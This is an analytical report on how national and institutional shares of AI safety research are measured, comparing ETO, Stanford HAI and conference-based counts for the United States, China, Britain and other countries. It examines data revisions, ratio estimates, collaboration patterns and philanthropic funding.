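The reversal is too abrupt to accept without an explanation. The American count fell by exactly half even though the total rose by 19%, from 1,278 to 1,521 papers. The United States' share fell from 62% to 26%, while China's rose from 25% to 53%. Stanford HAI calls this consistent with China's lead in AI publications generally, but China already had that lead in ETO's figures for 2017 to 2022, so that lead doesn't explain a sudden change in 2025.

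Rapid growth in Chinese submissions could account for much of China's rise. The apparent halving of American papers on these subjects at the same conferences is harder to explain. A change in the keywords or in how the index assigns countries could produce a swing like this, although there is no direct evidence of either. Applying the same keywords and affiliation rules to both years' papers would show whether American output really fell.

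## Has the American lead shrunk?

The American lead has very probably shrunk, though by less than the headline figures suggest. ETO published counts of AI safety papers in 2024, 2025 and 2026, each covering a later six-year period. The American share fell by almost half between the first count and the latest, while China's share stayed the same.

| Edition | Years covered | Safety papers | American share | Chinese share | American share, top-cited | Chinese share, top-cited |
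|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2025 | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2026 | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The 2024 figures are from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the 2025 figures from *Still a drop in the bucket*, and the 2026 figures from ETO's Research Almanac. All three cover 2019 to 2022, so a loss of 19 percentage points is large for such similar periods.

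By ETO's figures, the American lead over Europe among top-cited papers fell from 43 percentage points to 27. When ETO published the 2025 edition, it said only that American authors had dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to European ones on this measure, and that the drop might not mean anything because its numbers were "fuzzy estimates".

### Why the shares are misleading

Multiplying each share by the total gives a rough number of papers for each country. The 2026 numbers are exact.

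| Edition | American papers | Chinese papers | American papers per Chinese paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 12,000 | about 3,600 | 3.3 |
| 2025 | about 13,500 | about 5,400 | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 11,829 | 6,772 | 1.75 |

Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the total grew by about 15,000 papers. The American count grew by 1,500, the Chinese count by 1,800 and the European count by about 2,400. So at most 38% of the net increase had an author in the United States, China or Europe, although the three shares had added up to 71% in the 2024 edition. Many of the added papers probably had no recorded country, which lowers every national share, because researchers in the rest of the world are unlikely to have written most of the other 9,000.

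China's real share would then have grown somewhat, even though its measured share stayed flat. If a quarter of all papers lost their affiliations at random, a country with 40% of the papers would appear to have 30%, and a country that had risen from 12% to 16% would still appear to be at 12%.

The change between the 2025 and 2026 editions is stranger, because the American count fell by about 1,700 papers. The newer edition drops 2018, when the field was small, and adds 2024, when it was much larger. American output was growing over these years, so the count should have risen. The fall means that ETO now counts fewer American papers from the years that both editions cover.

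### What ETO changed in 2025

In October 2025, between these two editions, ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* described a major revision of the Merged Academic Corpus. Most affiliations in the corpus had previously come directly from its data sources. ETO now uses its own software to identify the organisation and country from the affiliation as originally written. The new method added more than 3.5 million country affiliations. It also corrected wrong ones, which ETO warned had lowered some publication counts.

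The same revision removed Web of Science, a commercial database owned by Clarivate, which reduced the number of publications in the corpus by about 7%. ETO checked the loss and found it "relatively uniform across regions and fields". A uniform loss would lower each country's count but leave its share unchanged.

The new affiliation software is therefore a more likely reason for the fall in the American share than the loss of Web of Science. ETO hasn't published the corrections by country, so outsiders can't tell how many American credits the software removed, or why more American credits than Chinese ones would have been wrong. The 3.5 million extra affiliations should have raised national shares generally, which makes the size of the American drop harder to explain.

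Missing affiliation data may be another cause. Jahn's *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* describes a loss of affiliations after OpenAlex, one of the corpus's main sources, released a new version in November 2025. Some records still listed the authors but no longer said where they worked, especially records of articles from Elsevier, the largest publisher. ETO's software can't identify a country from a missing affiliation, although another source may supply it. It is unknown whether this affected the 2026 safety count.

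None of this explains the fall from 40% to 30%, because ETO published the 2025 edition in April, almost six months before it announced the revision. But ETO had paused updates to many of its tools around the start of 2025 while it worked on the underlying sources.

### Why the ratio is a better guide

The ratio of American to Chinese papers largely avoids the problem of missing countries. It fell from 3.3 to 2.5 to 1.75. The published shares are rounded, so the first figure could be from 3.2 to 3.5 and the second from 2.4 to 2.7, but the ratio falls in either case. The ratio for top-cited papers also fell, from 2.9 to 2.4 to 1.8.

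The ratio is reliable only if errors affect both countries about equally, and there are reasons to doubt that they do:

- American safety papers may be more likely than Chinese ones to lack an affiliation, for example if more of them are available only as preprints. If that problem has become worse over time, the ratio exaggerates the narrowing.
- ETO's new software may have removed more American credits than Chinese ones. The ratio would then fall between editions even if neither country's output had changed.
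- China's output of ordinary AI papers is large and growing fast, so the number that ETO's classifier mistakes for safety research has probably grown too.
- The loss of China-based journals, which ETO says earlier versions of the corpus covered better, would work the other way, by hiding some of China's growth.

Comparing years within a single edition avoids the second problem, because ETO used the same software for all of them.

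### Estimating the ratio year by year

The tables in the 2026 edition give each country's total for 2019 to 2024 and its growth over the period. American output grew by 66% and Chinese output by 365%, so the United States published 1.66 times as many safety papers in 2024 as in 2019, and China 4.65 times as many. The ratio of American to Chinese papers must therefore have fallen by a factor of 2.8 (4.65 ÷ 1.66) between those two years.

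To find the ratio itself, one has to assume something about how the growth was spread over the period. If output rose by the same number of papers each year, the average year lies halfway between the first and the last:

papers in 2019 = total ÷ 6 ÷ average of 1 and the growth multiple

- United States: 11,829 ÷ 6 ÷ 1.33 ≈ 1,480 papers in 2019, and about 2,460 in 2024
- China: 6,772 ÷ 6 ÷ 2.825 ≈ 400 papers in 2019, and about 1,860 in 2024

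If each country's output instead grew by a constant percentage each year, American output rose about 11% a year, from about 1,510 papers to 2,500, and Chinese output rose about 36% a year, from about 460 to 2,130.

| Year | American papers per Chinese paper, steady linear growth | American papers per Chinese paper, steady percentage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
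| 2021 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 2022 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

On either assumption, the United States produced more than three times as many safety papers as China in 2019, but only 1.2 or 1.3 times as many in 2024. Its lead in absolute numbers also shrank, from over 1,000 papers a year to between about 370 and 600. These are estimates, and real growth was surely less even. The Almanac's chart of yearly output by country is a better source for any single year.

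The two assumptions give fairly similar results for the past, but different dates for when China would overtake the United States: 2025 with steady percentage growth and 2031 with linear growth.

### How much of the fall came from the revision?

The yearly estimates can also be used to separate the effect of the revision from that of newer papers. Extending them back one year gives a rough estimate of the count in ETO's revised data for 2018 to 2023, the period the 2025 edition covers.

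| Count for 2018–2023 | American papers | Chinese papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 edition | about 13,500 | about 5,400 | 2.5 |
| Estimated from the 2026 edition | about 10,700 | about 5,000 | 2.1 |

The revised data have about a fifth fewer American papers and about 7% fewer Chinese ones for the same six years. The loss of Web of Science could account for all of the Chinese reduction but only about a third of the American one. The rest of the American reduction presumably comes from corrected or missing affiliations.

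Changes to the data lowered the ratio from 2.5 to 2.1, and replacing 2018 with 2024 lowered it further to 1.75, so each accounts for roughly half of the fall. This split depends on an estimate for 2018, but the figure for that year is small enough that both growth assumptions give about the same result.

It isn't clear which edition is more accurate. ETO reports that its new affiliation data perform better than the old, which is a reason to prefer the 2026 figures. But in its documentation for a related tool that uses the same corpus, ETO acknowledges that some publications still have no country or the wrong one.

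### Could the narrowing be an error in the data?

As a rough rule, ETO assumes that the latest two years in the corpus may be missing many papers. This was a bigger problem for the earlier editions, which came out about 15 months after the period they covered. Papers from 2024 had longer to reach the corpus before ETO last updated the Almanac site, in August 2026. Late papers affect the ratio only if one country has more of them. China probably does, in which case the true ratio for 2024 is even lower.

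Missing American affiliations are a more serious worry. For the ratio to have stayed at its 2019 level, American output would also have had to grow by 365%, to about 7,000 papers in 2024. The 2026 edition implies about 2,500. It is very hard to believe that the corpus contains 4,500 American safety papers from a single year that it doesn't credit to the United States, and hardly any Chinese papers with the same problem.

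A smaller error is quite possible. Suppose the corpus fails to credit a quarter of American safety papers from 2024, but credits all the Chinese ones and has complete records for 2019. The 2024 ratio would then be 1.6 to 1.8 instead of 1.2 to 1.3, but it would still have halved in five years.

Other countries' growth rates also suggest that the American lead has shrunk. Research output grew more slowly in the United States than in any other country in ETO's top ten. France was the next slowest, at 109%, and India the fastest, at 1,481% from a very small base. Missing affiliations could lower the growth rates of all these countries, but they would put the United States last by so much only if they were concentrated in American papers.

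Stanford HAI counted 2.4 American conference papers for every Chinese one in 2024, about twice the ratio implied by ETO's data for that year. The American lead may well have lasted longer at a few selective conferences than in the field as a whole. ETO's data do not cover 2025, the year of the doubtful reversal.

### Is this about safety or about AI in general?

China has been gaining on the United States in most areas of AI research. ETO reports that research on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles and systems of several cooperating agents, has grown 268% in China and 28% in the United States since 2019. The ratio of American to Chinese papers therefore fell by a factor of 2.9, almost exactly as much as in safety research. China now has 19% of all papers on autonomy, and the United States has 18%.

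Hung finds a similar trend for AI publications as a whole, using OpenAlex alone and fractional counting. The American share fell from 18.5% in 2020 to 12.0% in 2025. Such trends can reverse. In the same data, China's share fell from 28.7% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015, then more than doubled over the next ten years.

But safety research has changed more than AI research as a whole. One can split the ratio of safety papers into two parts:

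American safety papers ÷ Chinese safety papers = (American AI papers ÷ Chinese AI papers) × (safety's share of American AI papers ÷ safety's share of Chinese AI papers)

For 2017 to 2022, ETO counted about 1.2 million AI papers, 18% of them American and 25% Chinese. Combining these figures with the safety counts gives:

| | 2017–2022 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| American AI papers per Chinese AI paper | 0.72 | 0.57 |
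| Safety's share of American AI papers | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Safety's share of Chinese AI papers | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| American safety papers per Chinese safety paper | 3.3 | 1.75 |

About a third of the fall comes from China's growing lead in AI research generally. The rest comes from changes in the share of each country's AI research that is about safety. In an article on the 2024 edition, the news site Semafor reported similar starting points, with safety accounting for 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1% of Chinese ones.

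The fall in the American percentage is suspicious, however. Between the two periods, the number of American AI papers rose by about a fifth, while the number of American safety papers fell slightly. American researchers may have put relatively less effort into safety, but that would be odd when interest in the subject was growing quickly. Instead, the revision may have removed a larger share of American credits from safety papers than from other AI papers. The small rise in the Chinese percentage is easier to accept, although it could partly reflect the classifier's mistakes.

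### How much narrowing is well supported

There is good evidence that the United States went from publishing more than three times as many safety papers a year as China in 2019 to less than twice as many in 2024. ETO's latest data put the 2024 ratio at 1.2 or 1.3, but nobody outside ETO has checked the affiliation records that this precision depends on. American output grew throughout, so the ratio fell because Chinese output grew faster. The fall in the American share from 40% to 21% can't be used to measure this change, because some newer papers have no country recorded and the two figures use different methods of assigning papers to countries.

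A recount of every year from 2017 onwards, using one version of the corpus and one set of affiliation rules, would resolve most of the uncertainty. It should leave papers with no known country out of the total. ETO is in the best position to do it, since anyone else would have to rely on OpenAlex for the affiliations. An easier check would be to open a few hundred safety papers with no known country from 2019 and from 2024 and read where the authors worked. If the American proportion of these papers is much higher in 2024, the lead has shrunk less than the current data suggest.

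## Where do Britain and the other mid-sized producers stand?

Britain has 2,471 safety papers for 2019 to 2024, a little over a third as many as China. It ranks fourth, just behind Germany, although ETO ranked it third in the 2025 edition. This broad count doesn't support the common view of AI safety as an American and British field. Among top-cited papers, Britain is still third, with 313, but far behind the United States and China.

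Britain looks better relative to its population, but it isn't unusual among rich English-speaking countries. It has about 36 safety papers per million people, compared with about 35 in the United States, 36 in Canada and 44 in Australia.

The table compares countries by top-cited rate, the share of their safety papers that are top-cited, calculated from ETO's totals.

| Country | Safety papers | Top-cited papers | Top-cited rate |
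|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1,186 | 230 | 19.4% |
| Singapore | at most 931 | 165 | at least 17.7% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 209 | 14.1% |
| United States | 11,829 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 916 | 13.5% |
| Britain | 2,471 | 313 | 12.7% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 264 | 10.2% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 100 | 9.6% |
| France | 1,159 | at most 99 | at most 8.5% |
| India | 2,327 | 100 | 4.3% |

ETO lists only the top ten countries on each measure. Singapore isn't on the list for number of papers, so it has no more than Japan, which is tenth with 931. France isn't on the list for top-cited papers, so it has no more of them than South Korea, which is tenth with 99.

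The eight countries with exact figures have a combined rate of 12.7%. This is a fairer benchmark than the overall average of 10%, which includes papers with no recorded country, and those seem to be less influential. Britain's rate matches the benchmark, and Germany's is somewhat below it.

### Which country gets Google DeepMind's papers?

Part of Britain's reputation comes from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, which is headquartered in London. ETO's datasets use two different rules for such companies, so DeepMind's papers count as British under one and American under the other.

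The Research Almanac uses the ROR register to locate organisations. COKI's open-access statistics page *Google DeepMind (United Kingdom)*, which follows the register's entries, places the laboratory in Britain. According to ETO's documentation, the corpus also doesn't group sub-organisations under their parents. DeepMind's papers should therefore count for Britain, including those by its researchers in California.

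ETO's software has to tell "Google DeepMind" apart from "Google", and ETO acknowledges that it doesn't catch every variant of a name. The ROR register has several Google entries, including *Google (United Kingdom)*, a London company whose parent is Google (United States).

ETO's dataset on private companies follows the opposite rule. According to ETO's documentation, it credits most subsidiaries' papers to the parent company and assigns them to the country where the parent has its headquarters. ETO's *Alphabet (including Google)* lists 9,420 AI papers from 2013 to 2023 for the American company, presumably including DeepMind's. ETO archived this dataset in May 2026, but people can still download it and get a different answer from the Almanac's.

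The choice makes little difference to the broad count. DeepMind isn't among the ten companies with the most safety papers in the Almanac, where Baidu is tenth with 76 and the leader has 363. There are two possibilities:

- ETO counts DeepMind separately, so it has at most 76 papers. Taking all of them away from Britain would leave it with at least 2,395, still fourth and ahead of India.
- ETO has merged DeepMind into Google. Moving its papers to Britain would then add at most 363, for a total of up to 2,834. Britain would pass Germany but still have less than half as many papers as China.

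Britain's count of top-cited papers is a little more sensitive to how DeepMind papers are counted. The same reasoning puts the total between 240 and 432, instead of 313. At 240 Britain would fall behind Germany, and at 432 it would still have less than half of China's total. Both extremes are unlikely, because a DeepMind paper with a co-author at a British university counts for Britain either way.

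*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted only papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. It found 80 from January 2022 to July 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, so nearly all of Britain's share of these papers depends on whether DeepMind is counted as British or American.

### British work that a count of papers misses

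The British government set up the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. ETO's figures end with 2024, so they could cover only about the institute's first 14 months. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its research leaders previously led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

Much of the institute's research consists of testing models, often before their release. DSIT, the government department that runs the institute, reports that it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In April 2026 the institute received Mythos, a model that Anthropic was keeping from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that no other government body outside the United States had access for safety testing. The institute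 released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes some of its work as papers, such as a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people. It publishes other results as blog posts or reports, which a database of scholarly articles may miss. In one such result, the institute found that two recent models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking abilities as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

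It would also miss Inspect, the institute's free tool for testing models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. They also identify as a weakness that the institute has no legal power to demand access to models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days, but its most distinctive research depends on decisions made in the United States.

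Britain also pays for safety research in other countries. The institute's Alignment Project fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the first 60 projects span eight countries and that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. A paper that a grant-holder in Canada writes with this money counts for Canada, because ETO assigns papers by where the authors work, not by who funded them.

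The independent groups around the institute include Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. ETO's definition leaves out most policy work, so it probably misses much of what the think tank publishes. It probably also misses some of Oxford's work, since the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has recently published papers on insuring AI risks and on a planned British law. Even *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, a paper on removing knowledge from models, might not qualify, because ETO normally excludes research agendas.

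Britain is prominent mostly because of its work on the most advanced models and on policy. This work adds little to the total of 56,000 papers, which are largely about subjects such as robustness and explainability.

### India, Germany and Canada

India's output of safety papers grew almost 16-fold (1,481%) between 2019 and 2024. If growth was steady, India published about 45 to 65 papers in 2019 and 730 to 1,020 in 2024. The same method gives 610 to 640 papers for Germany in 2024 and 570 to 590 for Britain. India ranks fifth for the whole period but was probably third in 2024.

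Few of India's papers have had much influence so far. They average 13 citations, compared with 37.8 for British papers. That average may be lower because the papers are new, but their newness doesn't explain why only 4.3% rank in the top tenth by citations for their year. At the combined rate of 12.7%, India would have about 296 top-cited papers instead of 100.

Classification mistakes could explain some of this. If the wrongly included papers are spread across countries in the same proportions as AI research in general, about 1,500 of the 2,327 Indian papers classified as safety research aren't about safety. Such papers would also lower India's citation average, since ETO found in its 2025 edition that safety papers average 28 citations and AI papers in general average 16. Checking a sample of a few hundred Indian papers would show how much of the growth is in safety research.

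Germany has the opposite profile, with moderate growth of 139% and a large, established research base. The Technical University of Munich contributed to 340 papers, or 13% of the German total. They average 27.5 citations, below the German average of 32.3. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and industrial equipment, contributed to another 93, more than the chip maker Nvidia. Bosch's papers average 59.6 citations. This fits the idea that a country with a big car industry can rank high on a broad count of AI safety research, though 93 papers are under 4% of Germany's output.

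Canada has fewer papers than any of these countries but a higher top-cited rate than the United States. Its best-known centre is Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, leads the *International AI Safety Report* and sits on the British institute's advisory board. Mila isn't among ETO's ten leading organisations. Its researchers often also hold posts at Montreal universities, so the databases may list some of their papers under the university instead, which would lower Mila's total but not Canada's.

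### Why do Australia and Singapore do so well?

Australia has 230 top-cited papers, while the combined rate would give it about 151. The difference is too large to be due to chance. A few famous papers don't explain it either, since Australia's top-cited papers average 189.5 citations, nearly identical to Britain's average. Singapore's result depends more on one university, Nanyang Technological University, which contributed to 75 of the country's 165 top-cited papers.

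Full counting probably helps both countries because it favors international papers. Researchers in a small country have fewer potential partners at home and tend to write more of their papers with foreigners.

Suppose that in both a small country and a large one, 8% of domestic papers and 20% of joint papers reach the top tenth. Suppose also that every joint paper has authors in two countries, so fractional counting gives each country half the credit.

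| | Small country | Large country |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic papers | 300 | 7,500 |
| Joint papers | 700 | 2,500 |
| Top-cited papers, full counting | 164 | 1,100 |
| Top-cited rate, full counting | 16.4% | 11.0% |
| Top-cited papers, fractional counting | 94 | 850 |
| Top-cited rate, fractional counting | 14.5% | 9.7% |

The small country has a much higher rate, even though its researchers do only as well as the large country's on each kind of paper. Fractional counting would cut the small country's top-cited total by 43% and the large country's by 23%, but it would hardly change the gap between their rates. Full counting therefore probably accounts for a good deal of Australia's total of 230, but Australia's rate would probably still be high under fractional counting.

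Australian researchers may still contribute substantially to their joint papers, and foreign colleagues may seek them out because they are good. Testing this would require comparing Australia's domestic papers with other countries' domestic papers, and nobody seems to have published that comparison for safety research.

Singapore also has some influence that doesn't come from papers, because its government brings together researchers from rival countries to agree on what the field should study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers were Casper and Mindermann (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee are from Chinese organisations, four from American ones, three from Singapore and two from Mila.

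### Who works with the United States and who with China?

The best evidence on international ties covers AI research as a whole, not safety. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) uses almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 to examine which countries' researchers write papers together and which cite each other.

Raw numbers of joint papers mostly reflect countries' size. In 2021, for example, France wrote 198 papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but those were 5% of Italy's international papers and 15% of Tunisia's. Gallo and colleagues therefore generated 500 random networks for each year, keeping each country's number of partners and total collaborations about the same on average. They then measured how far each real tie differed from the random ones:

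z = (actual joint papers − average in the random networks) ÷ standard deviation in the random networks

A z-score above 2 means that the tie between two countries is clearly stronger than their sizes would predict. From 2017 to 2021, the United States had such ties with 46 countries and China with 17. The United States and China write more papers together than any other pair of countries, but fewer than expected, and the shortfall has grown since 2000.

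They also followed how the 30 most productive countries' ties, in both joint papers and citations, changed between 2000 and 2021.

| Trend | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | Britain, Germany |
| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Closer to both | Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands |
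| Closer to China, no clear trend with the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

The table shows how countries' collaboration has changed, not which countries are allied. India works with the United States less than it did, but still more than its size would predict. Australia's place in the table is uncertain because in a second version of the analysis it moved closer to both countries.

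Simple counts of joint AI papers are consistent with this for Singapore and Australia. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Singapore's no exception* reports that Singapore wrote more AI papers with China than with the United States throughout 2016 to 2021, and that Australia had come to do the same by 2021. If safety research follows the same pattern, some of the top-cited safety papers from Singapore and Australia also count as Chinese papers.

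People could check whether it follows that pattern using ETO's Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics, a free dataset that gives the number of joint AI safety papers for each pair of countries in each year. The dataset has two drawbacks for smaller producers. It leaves out any year in which a pair has fewer than 25 joint papers, and Australia published only about 105 to 110 safety papers in 2019, so a partner would have to be on nearly a quarter of them to appear. It also counts a paper with authors in three countries once for each of the three pairs, so adding up a country's pairs overstates how many of its papers are international.

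The dataset has no citation figures, so it can't show whether joint papers account for Australia's high top-cited rate. ETO's free overlay of safety tags for OpenAlex could show this, since OpenAlex lists both citations and affiliations.

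## Which institutions write the papers, and does a narrower definition change the answer?

Universities lead ETO's broad count, and two of the top three institutions are Chinese. In narrower counts, the prominent institutions are usually Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of that difference is real, and the rest arises because people making narrow counts often search only well-known laboratories' publications.

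The table lists the ten organisations with the most safety papers in ETO's Research Almanac for 2019 to 2024. Its last column is calculated from ETO's totals.

| Organisation | Country | Safety papers | Top-cited papers | Top-cited rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | United States | 646 | 126 | 19.5% |
| Tsinghua University | China | 588 | 145 | 24.7% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | 494 | 83 | 16.8% |
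| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | United States | 452 | 86 | 19.0% |
| Stanford University | United States | 445 | 93 | 20.9% |
| University of California, Berkeley | United States | 412 | 87 | 21.1% |
| Google | United States | 363 | 119 | 32.8% |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | United States | 358 | at most 73 | at most 20.4% |
| Technical University of Munich | Germany | 340 | at most 73 | at most 21.5% |
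| Microsoft | United States | 326 | 86 | 26.4% |

No organisation dominates. Carnegie Mellon appears on just over 1% of all safety papers, and the ten together appear on at most 8%.

Tsinghua has more top-cited papers than any other organisation and a higher top-cited rate than any American university in the table. Chinese research also seems somewhat more concentrated than American research. Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences contributed to at most 16% of China's safety papers, while Carnegie Mellon and MIT contributed to at most 9% of America's. But the academy is a network of more than a hundred research institutes, so its third place isn't really comparable with a university's.

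ETO named Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the biggest producers in its 2025 edition, and Tsinghua was the only non-American organisation in the top ten. Google is now seventh, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Technical University of Munich have entered the list. Both changes fit the unexplained loss of American credits in the revised data, and Google's total would also be lower if ETO now counts Google DeepMind separately.

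### Companies on the broad count

IBM (241 papers), Amazon (194), Tencent (162), Alibaba (125) and Meta (124) follow Google and Microsoft. The ten leading companies account for at most 3% of all safety papers.

Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu together have 363 papers, the same number as Google alone. The six American companies in the top ten have 1,331, or 3.7 times as many as the three Chinese ones, so the American lead is about twice as large among these companies as it is overall. But the Chinese companies' papers are well cited, averaging between 63 and 78 citations, compared with 59 for Amazon's and 45 for IBM's.

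OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in the top ten, so neither can have more than 76 papers. Both are much smaller than Google, but the databases also seem to miss a lot of their work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, because it leaves out research that companies publish only on their own websites. The study's data also lacked the full record of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. ETO has four other sources, which may include some of this work.

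### A narrower count at three conferences

In 2026 a team of researchers counted safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model, the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that the conferences had accepted since 2019. The model put each paper in one of four classes:

- safety of frontier AI, including misalignment
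- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

Only the first class counts as safety, so the definition is much narrower than ETO's. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, as safety. It then assigned each one a topic and scored how central safety was to it on a seven-point scale.

The table compares the results with Stanford HAI's count of papers on "security and safety", one of four topics in its responsible-AI category. HAI's count covers six conferences, including these three.

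| Year | Safety papers at three conferences, chosen by a language model | Share of accepted papers | Security and safety papers at six conferences, chosen by keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 162 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 168 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 215 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 285 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 276 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 521 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 641 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | – |

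Between 2019 and 2025, the keyword count grew fourfold and the language model's count more than eightyfold. HAI's three extra conferences are unlikely to explain the difference in 2019, since by 2025 the language model's count at three conferences was higher than HAI's at six. The keywords probably pick up a lot of older work on attacks and robustness that has little to do with frontier AI. The rise from 0.3% to 8.3% shows how quickly researchers took up the problems of today's most advanced models, but it is a poor measure of interest in safety more generally. HAI reports that responsible AI as a whole has stayed at around 8% of papers at the general conferences since 2019.

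Three-quarters of the conference team's safety papers are from 2025 and 2026, which ETO's figures don't cover. The team found only 585 from 2019 to 2024, about 1% of ETO's total for those years. So ETO's ranking of institutions mostly describes the field before this kind of research became common at the big conferences.

Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by training methods for alignment (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), in which researchers try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023.

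The effect of this mix of topics on China's share is hard to predict. China is strong in adversarial robustness, but that makes up only an eighth of these papers. However, most of the recent papers are presumably about language models, where China is also strong.

### Who wrote the conference papers?

The team compiled a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It searched for these names on the first page and in the acknowledgments of about 2,300 of the papers, and had a language model check each match.

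Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The order changes when each paper counts only for the organisation that led the work. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, then comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. This method somewhat favours MATS and Mila, because a paper counts for a company only if the company's own authors led it, but can count for a training programme that the authors merely thank.

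The team looked for organisations known for safety, which leaves out most university departments. These figures therefore don't show that Google DeepMind publishes more frontier safety research than Tsinghua or Carnegie Mellon. Google DeepMind's 107 papers are less than 5% of the total, and a large university could well have more.

Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that the team could read in full, only 150 (16%) had a link to a listed organisation or funder. The team thinks it missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which would raise the share to about 17%. In 2019, five of nine papers had such a link. Listed groups now publish far more than they did then, but output from other researchers has grown much faster, from four papers to 804.

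Most safety papers at the leading conferences now come from people with no visible link to the best-known developers, perhaps because models with downloadable weights have made it possible to do a lot of this work at a university. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, an article on ETO's first edition, had argued that safety researchers would have to work for big technology companies because nobody else could afford enough computing power. That may be true of some experiments on the largest models.

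Some of the 804 papers may be only loosely related to severe risks. The team didn't score papers for relevance to human extinction or similar catastrophes because it found that language models judged this poorly and people sometimes disagreed about it.

### How much do philanthropic funders matter?

Private donors have had a large role in funding the specialised safety groups. Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, is thanked in 120 of the conference papers, more than Google DeepMind appears on. The next most common philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, which has ties to the effective altruism movement, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, with 8.

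Most of this money has gone to groups in the United States and Britain. In Britain, Open Philanthropy has supported the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. Its grants probably help explain why specialised safety groups are concentrated in a few places such as Berkeley, London and Oxford. If most of the money comes from one donor, that donor's view of which problems and people are promising can affect where the field grows.

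But Open Philanthropy's 120 papers are only 5% of the total. Government science agencies, including China's, presumably paid for many more, but this comparison excludes them. Donors therefore seem to have had a big influence on the specialised groups but a small one on conference research as a whole.

Donors might also fund research that companies neglect. Delaney and colleagues looked for such gaps in their 2024 survey of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Of the 80 papers in the survey, 31 were about better ways to use human feedback and 19 were about interpretability. Only one was about "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to study them, and none was about risks from several AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues expected both areas to progress slowly without outside support. The conference count includes 45 papers on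 multi-agent safety but only five on model organisms.

### Could someone sort the conference papers by country?

The conference team has published no national breakdown, but someone could compile one from its open data. The data lists all 2,328 papers with links to their pages on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions and reviews, and the code is public. The affiliations are on the papers' first pages, which the team has already searched for the names on its list. Compiling the breakdown would mean extracting every institution and looking up its country, for example in the ROR register. A random sample of 400 papers would be enough for a rough estimate.

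The closest existing figures are HAI's for responsible AI, in which China overtook the United States in 2025, but there is now more reason to be cautious about them. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave 669 American papers and 268 Chinese ones for 2024. The next edition raised both 2024 counts by about a fifth, to 788 and 322, but left the total at 1,278. HAI had presumably changed how it finds or records affiliations.

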